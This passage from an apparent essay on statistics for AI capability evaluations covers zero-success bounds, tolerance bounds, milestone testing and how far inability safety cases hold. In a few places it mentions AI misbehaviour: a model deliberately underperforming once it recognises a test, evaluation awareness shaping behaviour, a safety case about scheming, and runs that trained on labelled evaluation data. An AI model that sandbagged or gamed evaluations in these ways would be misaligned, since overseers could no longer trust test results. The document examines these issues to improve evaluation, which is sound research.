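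Single runs do not show how much of the spread in scores is luck. Liu and colleagues repeated the current test three times for two agents and found standard deviations of 2.5 and 4.4 points. When they retested finished programs, measurement noise appeared to account for about a third of the variance between one agent's runs. With only three runs, the 95 percent interval for that ratio extends from 0.07 to 3.30, which is too wide to be of much use.

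The defence also assumes that the tasks are independent. In PostTrainBench, an agent that misunderstands the function-calling data may fail with all four base models. Miller found that accounting for groups of questions about the same passage tripled the standard errors on one reading test.

More tasks cannot remove an error that affects all of them, such as an unsuitable harness. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed nine agent benchmarks on which language models had run in two or three harnesses each. It measured reliability as the share of the variance in models' relative scores that reflects lasting differences between the models. Reliability ranged from 0.15 to 0.84, and an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised it by at most 0.10. On the least reliable benchmark, it would have risen only from 0.148 to 0.153, because the ranking of the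 models depended so much on the harness. Rankings of complete agents, each a language model in a particular harness, were already very reliable, at 0.94 or more.

Hardy and colleagues found that using a few tasks from each of many benchmarks was better for ranking models across varied work than using many tasks from one. Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. The full set of tests cost more than $47,000, but the researchers project that about 14 tasks per benchmark would reach a reliability of 0.71 for $8,144.

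A developer who wants to know how often an agent can train a model to have a particular dangerous skill can't average over other tasks, so they have to repeat the same task.

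## What does a row of failed runs rule out?

When an agent attempts a task several times and always fails, it may be unable to do the task, or it may sometimes succeed and have been unlucky in these runs. Bad luck becomes less plausible as the number of failed runs grows.

### No successes in n runs

If an agent succeeds with probability $p$ on each of $n$ independent runs, it fails all of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. An agent that succeeds on one run in five therefore fails three times in a row 51 percent of the time. In ten runs, it succeeds at least once 89 percent of the time. A developer who saw only three failures could easily call the agent incapable, even though a user who kept trying would probably see it succeed.

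To find out which success rates the failures rule out, we look for the rate at which an all-failure record has a probability of exactly 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

Any higher success rate would make $n$ failures in a row even less likely, so the evaluator can reject those rates with 95 percent confidence. The last column below shows how often an agent with the highest rate not rejected would succeed at least once in ten new tries.

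| Failed runs | Highest success rate not ruled out | Chance of a success in ten new tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 45% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 26% | 95% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 59 | 5% | 40% |
| 299 | 1% | 9.5% |

The exact binomial interval used earlier leaves 2.5 percent at each end, so its upper limit after three failures is 71 percent. An evaluator who claims inability needs only an upper limit and can put the whole 5 percent at that end. After $n$ straight failures, where $n$ is at least 30, that limit is close to $3/n$.

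Someone who misuses an agent can usually try more than once. If every try starts afresh, then after $n$ failures and no successes, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the chance of at least one success in $k$ new tries is $1 - 0.05^{k/n}$. This bound is 95 percent whenever $k$ equals $n$, so a row of failures, however long, can't rule out a high chance of success over the same number of new tries. Getting the bound for ten tries below 1 percent takes 2,981 failed runs.

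Large numbers of runs are expensive but sometimes affordable. On one PostTrainBench task, 299 runs of Claude Opus 4.6 would cost roughly $15,000 to $17,000 in processor rental and model fees, less than half the estimated cost of telling the two leading agents apart.

The probability that an agent is capable depends partly on what the evaluator believed before the runs, so a confidence bound alone does not give it. If an evaluator starts out thinking that success rates of 20 percent and zero are equally likely, three failures in a row lower the probability of the 20 percent rate from 50 to 34 percent, and ten lower it to 10 percent. If the two possible rates were 2 percent and zero, ten failures would lower the probability of the 2 percent rate only from 50 to 45 percent.

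*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same reasoning to tests in which a model produces no harmful output. Shifting the odds tenfold toward a harm rate of 0.5 percent over one of 1 percent takes 458 clean trials. A clean trial is much stronger evidence if a dangerous system would usually fail the safety test and a safe one would usually pass. If the dangerous system would fail 90 percent of the time and the safe one 10 percent, one clean trial provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts in a test where the rates are 0.1 and 0.05 percent. For agents that train models, a longer time limit or better tools can therefore add more evidence than extra runs, provided they make a capable agent much more likely to succeed.

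### Testing on after a success

The bound for an all-failure record stays valid if the evaluator checks after every run, as long as a single success ends the claim. Claiming a success rate below 5 percent requires 59 failures in a row, and checking the results early does not make that streak more likely.

Extending the test after a success makes a false claim more likely. A fixed plan of 93 runs with at most one success also supports a rate below 5 percent. But suppose the evaluator makes that claim if the first 59 runs all fail, and otherwise continues to 93 runs and accepts one success. An agent with a true rate of 5 percent then passes 7.5 percent of the time, because it has two chances to pass. More extensions would raise the error further.

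*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem. Developers often find a harmful behaviour, fix it and resume testing, so they need to know how likely the next session is to reveal a new kind of problem. The paper uses a confidence sequence, which lets a developer check an upper bound on that probability after every session and stop as soon as the bound is low enough.

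### When the scores all fall short

Counting each run as a success or failure ignores how far its score was from the threshold. If three runs score 20, 21 and 22 and the threshold is 90, a success on the next run seems much less likely than 63 percent. A one-sided tolerance bound uses this information. It gives a score that, with 95 percent confidence, at least 95 percent of future runs will stay below:

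$$U = \bar{x} + k_n s, \qquad k_n = \frac{t_{n-1,\,0.95}\!\left(1.645\sqrt{n}\right)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $n$ scores, and 1.645 is the 95th percentile of a standard normal distribution. The numerator is the 95th percentile of a noncentral $t$ distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom, which accounts for errors in both the estimated mean and standard deviation.

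The table in the *Reliability & Life Testing Handbook, Volume 1* gives factors of about 7.66 for three runs, 4.20 for five and 2.91 for ten. The factor for three runs is large mainly because three scores can lie close together by chance. In one in twenty sets of three, the estimated standard deviation is less than 23 percent of the true value.

PostTrainBench provides two examples. The models' official post-trained versions score 51.1, which can serve as an illustrative threshold, although nobody has proposed it as a sign of danger. In March, Rank and colleagues reported 23.2 ± 1.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 17.1 ± 4.5 for Claude Opus 4.5, from three passes each:

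$$23.2 + 7.66 \times 1.8 \approx 37.0, \qquad 17.1 + 7.66 \times 4.5 \approx 51.6$$

The first bound is well below 51.1, so the evidence supports the claim that at least 95 percent of passes by Claude Opus 4.6 would miss the threshold. The second bound is just above 51.1, so the evidence does not support the same claim about Claude Opus 4.5, even though that agent had the lower average.

The second result depends heavily on one rough estimate of the spread. Using the shared standard deviation of 2.5 points for all ten agents lowers the factor to about 2.9 and the bound for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 24. A developer who used this lower figure would have to justify assuming that the agents vary equally.

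### What the bell curve adds

All three passes by Claude Opus 4.6 scored below 51.1. Based only on the number of failures, up to 63 percent of future passes could still reach that score. The tolerance bound puts that share below 5 percent, but only because scores are assumed to follow a bell curve. Without that assumption, an evaluator would need 59 passes, all below 51.1, to make the same claim.

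The assumption is reasonable for a PostTrainBench total, which averages 28 runs, but it can be badly wrong for a single task. The agent in the earlier example scores 90 on a third of its runs and 1.5 on the rest. If three runs all score 1.5, the tolerance bound is also 1.5, but the agent would exceed it on a third of its runs.

The flight-delay experiments of Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka show that even a large sample can miss a separate group of high scores. The 47 rule-abiding runs of Hermes with GLM-5.3 Flash had a mean of 0.7379 and a standard deviation of 0.0112, which gives a tolerance bound of about 0.761, and none of those runs exceeded it. But four of the pairing's 52 runs trained on the labelled evaluation flights and scored at least 0.7855. If a user could train on such data too, nearly 8 percent of runs would exceed a bound meant to cover 95 percent of them.

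The bound also applies only to a single pass. If 5 percent of passes exceed it, ten passes have a 40 percent chance of including at least one that does. A claim about the best of many passes needs higher coverage and therefore a larger factor. For 99.9 percent coverage with three passes, the handbook's factor is 13.86, which raises the bound for Claude Opus 4.6 to 48.1. If the scores follow a bell curve that far from the mean, even the best of 50 passes would probably stay below 51.1, but three scores provide almost no evidence about whether they do.

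Keeping the best model for each task raises the score more than keeping the best complete pass. With the shared standard deviation of 2.5 points, the best of ten passes by Claude Opus 4.6 would average about 27. If a user ran each of the 28 tasks ten times and kept the best model for each, the earlier estimate of an 18-point gain would put the score at about 41. That estimate is rough because single-task scores often don't follow a bell curve, but it shows that a bound on passes can greatly understate what a persistent user would get.

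### Four milestones and forty failures

Some dangerous tasks are so long that an agent almost never completes them in a test. In 2024, Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues at Google DeepMind divided such tasks into milestones. They prepared the state an agent would be in at the start of each milestone, then ran the agent several times from there. If the task is to train a model with a particular skill, the milestones might be collecting suitable data, writing a training script that runs, producing a model that loads and reaching the threshold score.

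In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) ask what a record of only failures on such milestones implies about an agent that can keep trying. The answer depends on what the agent loses when it fails. In their model, the agent must pass $k$ milestones in order, and each attempt uses one unit of a budget $B$. After a success, the agent moves on to the next milestone. After a failure, it returns to the beginning (full reset), stays where it is (full retention) or returns to its last save point.

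Take four milestones with ten failures at each. If the success probabilities are $p_1$ to $p_4$, the chance of this record is the product of the four terms $(1-p_i)^{10}$. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use 97.5 percent confidence, so they keep every combination for which that chance is at least 2.5 percent. Among these, the chance of passing all four milestones in a row is highest when the probabilities are equal:

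$$(1-p)^{40} = 0.025 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 0.088, \qquad p^4 \approx 0.00006$$

Forty failures on the complete task would still be consistent with a success rate as high as 8.8 percent per trial. Dividing them between four milestones lowers that limit to 0.006 percent, because an agent that starts from the beginning has to pass all four in a row.

Under full reset, the agent completes the task only if it succeeds on four attempts in a row. In a budget of $B$ attempts, such a sequence can end at any of $B-3$ positions, so the risk is at most $(B-3)\,p^4$. This bound stays below 1 percent for up to 169 attempts. It slightly overestimates the risk, and an exact calculation raises the limit to 185 attempts.

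Under full retention, four successes anywhere in the budget are enough. The risk is then

$$\sum_{j=4}^{B}\binom{B}{j}\,p^j(1-p)^{B-j}$$

which is 0.8 percent for ten attempts and more than 1 percent for eleven. In ten attempts there are only seven ways to place four successes in a row, but 210 ways to place four successes in any positions. With 169 attempts and the same $p$, an agent that keeps its progress would complete the task more than 99.9 percent of the time.

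Extra testing helps much more under full reset. The next table shows how many attempts could be made before the risk could exceed 1 percent, given that every test run failed. The first and last result columns come from Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues. The middle column applies their counting formula to an agent that saves its work once, after the second milestone.

| Failures at each milestone | All progress lost | One save, halfway | All progress kept |
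|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 7 | 6 |
| 10 | 169 | 20 | 10 |
| 20 | 2,427 | 72 | 19 |
| 40 | 37,061 | 274 | 37 |

Doubling the tests from ten to twenty per milestone multiplies the supported budget by 14 under full reset but only about doubles it under full retention. A single save halfway through the task removes most of the advantage of full reset.

### Rereading a published evaluation

The example with forty failures is real. Phuong and colleagues tested two early Google models, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, on a task called "Implement paper". Both models failed all ten unguided runs at each of four milestones. The researchers reported that the chance of completing one whole trial was below 1 in 2,700, and made no claim about repeated attempts. Their Bayesian calculation started by treating every success rate at each milestone as equally plausible.

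Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that the published record could support 169 attempts or only ten, depending on how the agent's work survives a failure. The record doesn't show this, because every test started from a state the researchers had prepared. A reader who sees only the 1 in 2,700 figure therefore can't tell how safe it would be to let someone use the agent for a week.

Even the limit of ten attempts depends on strong assumptions. The milestones must be the only route to the goal, and the agent must be no more likely to succeed at a milestone in real use than in the test, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the link between test and real use the transport assumption and note that the test does not check it. They also cite a 2024 finding by Højmark and colleagues that milestone methods can underestimate how often agents complete whole tasks. For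 instance, an agent may understand code it wrote itself better than code the evaluators give it.

### What does an agent keep when training fails?

An agent that trains models usually keeps most of its work after a failed run. In the logged HumanEval run, the agent lost time on a first job that didn't finish, but it still had its data set, training script and filter for test problems, and only needed to reduce the number of examples. When the next model failed to load, the agent added the missing file without retraining.

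Agents seem to commonly train a model several times within one attempt. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) analysed 1,338 attempts by agents to post-train models and found an average of 3.8 training jobs and 13.8 evaluations per attempt. In one attempt, Claude Code trained four successive versions of a model for school arithmetic and raised its accuracy from 10 to 65 percent within four hours. *TrainExplorer* goes further with a system designed to store working pieces of code, start each new experiment from a chosen earlier one and change a single component at a time.

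Some failures erase work. A training job that crashes before it saves a checkpoint has to start again, and a job that overwrites the only good model can leave the agent worse off than before. Even an agent that keeps all its files may be unable to use them if it has only 20 minutes left before the time limit.

Evaluators usually give each new agent run an empty workspace so that the runs are independent. In the flight-delay experiments, nothing carried over from one run to the next. This is good practice for measuring variance, but an attacker does not have to follow it. They could copy the scripts, data and partly trained models from a failed run into the next one, or ask the agent to read the old logs first. A limit calculated for runs that start from scratch would then be far too generous.

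Even assuming full retention can understate the risk, because the calculation caps the agent's chance at a given milestone at the rate in the test. Agents learn from error messages and failed experiments, so their chance can rise above that rate. The agents that Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested did clearly better when new attempts built on earlier ones. If every failure raises the next attempt's chance of success, even ten attempts may carry a risk above 1 percent. Without evidence about what an agent retains and learns, a developer should use the limit for full retention and test whether the success rate rises when the agent can see its earlier attempts.

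### Failures with a common cause

All these calculations multiply probabilities, which is valid only if one failure does not make the next more likely. Suppose an agent relies on a hosted service that works properly on one day in five, and every run succeeds on those days and fails on the others. The agent's overall success rate is 20 percent, but ten runs on the same day have an 80 percent chance of all failing. If the runs are spread out, one on each of ten days, that chance is 11 percent, the same as for independent runs.

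Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka checked for this kind of problem in their experiment with the larger GLM-5.3. The first and second halves of the runs had the same average to four decimal places, so there was no sign that the service had drifted. If every run fails and evaluators record only success or failure, this comparison can't reveal drift because both halves are identical. Evaluators can still look for a common cause in the scores and logs.

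A fault in the task set-up can also make every run fail. Say there is a 10 percent chance that an unnoticed fault, such as a missing permission, makes success impossible. An agent that would otherwise succeed half the time then has a 10.1 percent chance of failing ten runs in a row and a 10.0 percent chance of failing a hundred, so the last 90 runs add almost no evidence. Kaur describes the same limit for a model that recognises a test and adopts one strategy throughout, such as deliberately underperforming. All its failures then result from a single decision, however many prompts the evaluators use.

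Dividing a task into milestones can lose all its benefit when the results share a hidden cause. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example in which, for each new use of the agent, either every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. If the probability that every attempt succeeds is 8.8 percent, separate tests at each milestone succeed 8.8 percent of the time. Multiplying four such rates gives 0.006 percent, but the true chance of completing the task is 8.8 percent, because an agent that passes the first milestone will pass the others too. Forty failures spread over the milestones then rule out no more than forty failures on the complete task.

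Agents also share habits. In *TrainExplorer*, Claude Code changed its training strategy only 9.5 percent of the time, compared with 37.5 percent for the paper's new system. *Athanor* (2026) reports that a team of agents post-training models converged on one collection of training data, and cites research showing that agents with the same model, harness and context behave alike.

Runs can be independent even if the agent has a fixed habit. If an agent chooses a bad strategy 95 percent of the time, independently in each run, the zero-success bound is correct for that agent in that set-up. The bound does not apply to a set-up that changes the habit. For example, a new tool or an added sentence in the prompt might lead the agent to choose the better strategy on nearly every run.

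GLM 4.7's March PostTrainBench scores in the OpenCode harness suggest that about 20 runs produced no improvement that counted. If those failures were independent, they would rule out an average success rate above 14 percent. *TrainExplorer* later reported results for the same model in ANDES, a system that gives the agent an interactive tool for creating training data. Its function-calling score rose from 1.5 to 85.7 and its total from 7.5 to 33.4, well above the best result in March. The earlier failures were evidence about GLM 4.7 in OpenCode, and they greatly understated what the model could do with better tools.

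Evaluators can reduce this risk by spreading their runs across several prompts, harnesses and days. Twenty failures across five harnesses are less likely to have one trivial cause than twenty failures in one. But the 14 percent bound then applies to the average success rate across the five harnesses, and an attacker would pick the best one. If the agent succeeds half the time in one harness and never in the other four, evaluators who do four runs in each have about a 6 percent chance of seeing no successes. With one run in each, the chance is 50 percent.

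## When can a claim of inability rest on few runs?

An inability argument uses a few tests to support a claim about everyone who might use the system. The developer chooses a task that a dangerous system should be able to do, tries to get the system's best performance on it, sees the system fail, and concludes that users will also fail to make it do the task. Chance affects every step, but more runs do not correct every error.

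A task can test for an ability that causing harm does not require. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. They reasoned that a scheming system would need both expert-level stealth and awareness of its own situation, and they tested the model for these abilities. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), by six outside reviewers, disputes the need for stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without any stealth. If severe harm does not require stealth, a model that fails a stealth test could still be dangerous, no matter how many times the test is run.

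Luck also affects whether a run shows the system's best performance. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), agents played each of 25 puzzle games once. One agent scored 4.76 on a game where the same method scored 47.62, 85.93 and 100 with other combinations of language model and reasoning effort. The paper treats the low score as a temporary failure, which is plausible, but one attempt can't show how often such failures happen.

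Finally, evaluators make few attempts and users may make many. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that all $n$ tests fail and at least one of $K$ later attempts succeeds is

$$P = (1-p)^n\left[1-(1-p)^K\right]$$

This is small when $p$ is tiny, because users fail too, and when $p$ is large, because the tests reveal it. It is largest when $(1-p)^K = n/(n+K)$, which gives

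$$P_{\max} = \frac{K}{n+K}\left(\frac{n}{n+K}\right)^{n/K}$$

With three tests and 100 later attempts, the probability that every test fails but at least one later attempt succeeds can be as high as 87 percent, which happens when the success rate is 3.5 percent. This worst-case probability falls to 50 percent with 30 tests and to 11 percent with 300.

To use this formula, a reader must know roughly how many attempts users will make and whether their set-up resembles the one tested. The reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind's case covered only the language model or also its harness, memory and tools, all of which affect $p$. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, which affects $K$.

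### More runs do not fix weak elicitation

Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to get a system's best performance out of it during a test. Let $C$ be the average score that a skilled user could get from an agent on a given budget, and $g$ the points that evaluators lose by using worse prompts, tools or harnesses. The mean of $n$ runs is then

$$\bar y = C - g + \bar\varepsilon, \qquad \mathrm{sd}(\bar\varepsilon) = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}$$

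where $\bar\varepsilon$ is the average luck of the runs and $\sigma$ the run-to-run standard deviation. More runs shrink the luck but leave $g$ unchanged. Suppose $C$ is 40, $g$ is 15 and $\sigma$ is 12. Three runs that average 25 give a 95 percent interval of roughly −5 to 55, which is nearly useless but does contain 40. A hundred runs give an interval of about 23 to 27. The extra runs have made the evaluators confident in a number that is 15 points too low.

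An agent's results can depend heavily on its instructions. *Automating ML for Science* gave some agents three extra documents. One told the agent to review the literature before touching any code, another explained how to keep all the processors busy, and the third was an hourly checklist to catch an agent drifting into small adjustments. With these documents, Claude Opus 4.6's average improvement over the published models rose from 10.4 to 20.1 percent, and Codex's rose from 4.4 to 8.1 percent. Noise is an unlikely explanation for the larger rise, because PFDelta, by far the most erratic of the six benchmarks with repeated runs, adds only about 1 point to the standard deviation of a 20-benchmark average. Repeating the original experiment a hundred times would probably have given a precise figure near 10 percent without showing that Claude could reach 20 percent with the extra documents.

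Noise and weak elicitation can also look alike. Gemini 3.1 Pro often finished a run without saving a usable model, and the researchers reran it until it did. On TIDMAD, the dark-matter benchmark, this took five runs, and the fifth produced the best result of the four agents, an improvement of 14.0 percent. An evaluator who stopped after three runs would have recorded three failures. Those failures may reflect weak elicitation rather than bad luck, since a harness that saved models automatically might well have prevented them. A wide spread between runs is often a sign that better elicitation would help, and the best run gives some idea of how much.

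Evaluators can check whether a score understates an agent's ability by making the agent's job easier and seeing whether the score rises. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two ways of doing this. In a test of writing software exploits, the harness prompted the model to keep trying whenever it stopped early without complete success. For some biology tests, Anthropic used a version of the model without the usual safety training, because refusals would have lowered the scores.

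A model might also perform differently because it recognises the test. In Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, an AI judge linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026) discusses these audits in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. The audits examined conduct, not skill, and Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 in internal use found no deliberate underperformance. But if a model did hold back whenever it noticed a test, every repeat would contain the same error.

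### When a few failures are strong evidence

A few failures can be strong evidence of inability if a capable agent would almost always have succeeded. In Kaur's earlier example, a capable agent succeeds 90 percent of the time and an incapable one 10 percent. At those rates, each failure divides the odds that the agent is capable by nine, so two failures divide them by 81.

Developers rarely know these rates, but they can estimate the first by running a stronger agent in the same set-up. If the stronger agent succeeds in all five of its runs, its success rate is above 55 percent with 95 percent confidence. An agent that good would fail eight times in a row less than 0.2 percent of the time. Eight failures therefore show that the tested agent is worse, but not that it can't do the task, because an agent that succeeds one time in twenty would fail all eight runs 66 percent of the time.

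Scores far below the threshold add evidence of inability when scores rise gradually with skill. They add much less on an all-or-nothing test like function calling, where an agent one correction away from a high score can still fall far below the threshold.

A small spread between runs helps only if evaluators have measured it well. With 52 runs per pairing, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka know each standard deviation to within about a quarter, if scores follow a bell curve, whereas an estimate from three runs can be far too low. Even a well-measured spread applies to only one set-up. In *Automating ML for Science*, Claude Opus 4.6 reliably improved the Mars-Bench model by about 46 percent, but by only 4.3 percent when the researchers let it change only numerical settings. An evaluator who tested only the restricted agent could have run it many times without seeing an improvement close to 46 percent.

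A claim of inability based on few runs is more convincing if every run fails at the same early step for a reason the evaluators understand. The reason may still be trivial, as with Gemini's unsaved models. An agent that looks stuck may also eventually succeed. In one session that *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* excluded from its results, an agent took 1,008 actions to finish the first level of a game, compared with a human baseline of 61.

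Evaluators can check how much an obstacle matters by removing it. If every run fails because the agent collects poor training data, they can supply good data and run the agent again. If it still scores far below the threshold, poor data wasn't the only obstacle, and the claim of inability becomes stronger. If it now succeeds, the claim holds only for users who can't get such data elsewhere.

If an agent fails many related tasks, bad luck is a less likely explanation for its failure on any one of them. But agents' skills are uneven. In *Automating ML for Science*, Codex had the lowest average of the four agents but the best result on two of the 20 benchmarks. Some of that may be luck, because each agent had only one scored run per benchmark. A developer worried about a particular skill should test it directly, even if the agent does badly on all similar tasks.

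### When a few failures are weak evidence

On some tasks, such as PFDelta, success depends on a single idea. If an agent has a one-in-twenty chance of finding the idea in each run, three runs will all miss it 86 percent of the time. Once someone finds the idea, other users can put it in their prompts, and the success rate may jump from 5 percent to nearly 100. The earlier failures are then hardly relevant, because they came from an agent that did not have the idea.

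Agents can also build on earlier work. One test in the card for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives the agent a set of RNA sequences with measured scores. The agent has to build a model that predicts the scores of other sequences, then design new sequences that score as high as possible. A second version also provides eight reports on earlier attempts by Claude Mythos Preview, with their scores. Mythos 5.1 did better on every measure in the second version. But Anthropic also allowed twice as many tokens and 24 hours of tool use instead of two, so the reports may account for only part of the gain. Either way, results from two-hour runs that start from scratch understate what a patient user could achieve.

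Running an agent many times costs little compared with the harm that a safety case is supposed to rule out. A hundred runs like the logged HumanEval run would cost around $3,500, and an agent that succeeds in 3 percent of runs would have a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The user would still need some way to tell which run had produced the good model.

A claim about today's agent can quickly become outdated. The card for Mythos 5.1 is dated 1 September 2026. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rated Opus 5.5's AI research abilities at or slightly above those of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two more models on 9 November. A new harness can matter as much as a new model, as it did for GLM 4.7 on PostTrainBench.

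Google DeepMind tries to allow for this by setting alert thresholds for dangerous abilities. If a model stays below an alert threshold, the company assumes that models it develops before the next regular test will not reach the dangerous level. The outside reviewers point out that developers are trying to improve some of these abilities, such as situational awareness, because the abilities make products more useful. The reviewers recommend that a safety case state which observations would make it invalid. For agents that train models, one such observation could be an artifact score halfway between the current best and the threshold.

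### What one success proves

Luck can also make an agent look better than it is. If an agent succeeds in its only run, its true success rate could still be as low as 5 percent at the 95 percent confidence level, so a company learns little about whether it can rely on the agent.

One verified success refutes the claim that an agent cannot do something. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), which proposes a way to audit AI research agents, explains that a recorded success shows that a route to the result exists, while repeated failures only limit how often a new attempt would find one. Its main audits used 96 attempts each, but if each attempt has a 1 percent chance of finding a particular route, there is still a 38 percent chance that all 96 will miss it.

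Evaluators have to verify the success. If the trained model scored just above the threshold, the questions may have been easy, so evaluators should test it again on new ones. They should also check the run for leaked answers. According to Kaur, if these checks have a 5 percent false-positive rate, a confirmed success multiplies the odds that the system is capable by twenty. A developer who sees one verified success in ten runs can still make a claim about the system's reliability, but can no longer say that it cannot do the task.

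### Three reported zeros

Developers' reports of failed tests often count different things. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) looked for such results in documents from eight developers. For three of them, the selected document reported no successes and gave a count. The last column of the table below gives the zero-success bound for each, assuming independent runs in the first row and randomly chosen tasks in the others.

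| Model | Reported result | What the result limits, with 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3-mini | 0 of 10 attempts at one task | Success rate per attempt at that task: below 26% |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 of 4 tasks, with 30 attempts allowed | Share of similar tasks it would solve within 30 attempts: below 53% |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 13 challenges, with 5 to 30 attempts each | Share of similar challenges it would solve within the attempts allowed: below 21% |

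The bounds are not comparable. OpenAI's result comes from repeated attempts at one task and is no evidence about others. Anthropic's rests on many more attempts but only four tasks, so it is weak evidence about tasks in general. Google DeepMind's combines challenges that were tested very different numbers of times, and five failures on a challenge are much weaker evidence than thirty.

For four other developers, the claim Singh selected had no denominator. Microsoft, for example, reported a 0 percent rate of self-harm defects for one model without saying how many tests that covered or whether it had rounded the figure. All seven documents date from 2025, and Singh looked for each developer's earliest report of a zero or near-zero result, so the audit doesn't show how common these practices are.

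### Eight attempts at modelling RNA

The 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a case closer to that of agents that train models. Anthropic ran the RNA test eight times per model and compared the results with those of 57 people who worked on the same problem for two to three hours. To pass the first of two thresholds, a model's mean score had to exceed the 75th percentile of the human scores. To pass the second, it had to exceed the best human score. Mythos 5.1 passed the first threshold on both prediction and design, and one of its eight attempts at prediction beat the best human score.

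A threshold on the mean works for judging typical performance, but it makes it too easy to claim inability. One success in eight attempts gives an exact confidence interval of 0.3 to 53 percent for the share of attempts that would beat the best human. If the true share is one in eight, a user who makes ten attempts has a 74 percent chance of at least one such result. The user could also identify the best prediction model fairly easily by testing each one on sequences with known scores. However, the best of 57 people is a demanding standard, and that person's score probably reflects some luck too.

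Anthropic's charts show individual attempts as well as the mean, but leave out those that scored below the median human, so readers can't see the full spread.

In another test, the agent predicts whether altered virus shells will assemble correctly. Anthropic ran the test eight times in each of five conditions. In three of these conditions, the agent could train its own protein model on supplied data. The threshold applies only to the condition in which the agent has neither a ready-made protein model nor training data. Mythos 5.1 exceeded the threshold, but a failure to do so would have been poor evidence about what it could do by training a model.

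Anthropic nevertheless concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. It based this mainly on weaknesses that experts had observed, such as a lack of original ideas and poor strategic judgement. Expert opinion varies too, and while two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, a third gave it 0 on a scale from 0 to 4.

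Anthropic no longer ran its automated tests of AI research ability because recent models had beaten the highest human scores on many of them. It based its judgement that Mythos 5.1 could not replace its researchers mainly on its staff's daily use of the model, supported by measures of how fast its research was progressing. METR, which had ten working days of access, reached a similar conclusion from benchmark results, an interview and a few tests of its own. In one of these tests, a limited-budget version of a contest to train a small language model quickly, Mythos 5.1 did markedly better than earlier Claude models. METR's doubts about the model came from tasks that require more judgement. METR's summary in the card doesn't give the number of runs.

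The zero-success bound does not apply to these conclusions because they are not based on a series of failed runs. The reasoning is sensible where tests have become too easy, but it is harder for an outsider to judge how much the conclusions would change with different experts, staff or projects.

### A claim that eight runs can support

A developer with only a few failed runs can still make a useful claim by stating its limits. An invented example might read:

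> Between 2 and 20 November 2026, the agent (model version M in harness H) tried eight times to train base model B to score at least 60 on test T. It failed each time, with scores from 14 to 24. Each attempt had ten hours, one H100 processor and internet access, and started from the scripts, data and best model of the developer's earlier attempts. If attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, the success rate in this set-up is below 31 percent with 95 percent confidence. The developer believes the rate is much lower. All eight attempts failed to produce good training data, and the agent scored below 30 in three further attempts that used an expert's data. A stronger agent reached 60 in all five of its attempts under the same conditions. The claim covers one attempt by a user with this budget. It expires on 1 February 2027, or as soon as any new model, harness or published method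 scores above 40.

The first paragraph states what the runs establish by themselves, and the second gives reasons to believe more. Readers who reject those reasons can still use the 31 percent figure. The starting files matter because a user could save the same kind of material. The early expiry at 40 gives the developer time to run new tests before an agent reaches 60.

The claim does not cover ten attempts, and the eight failures alone could not support a claim that did. They leave open a chance as high as 98 percent of at least one success in ten new attempts. To bring that limit below 10 percent through testing alone, the developer would need 285 failed runs.
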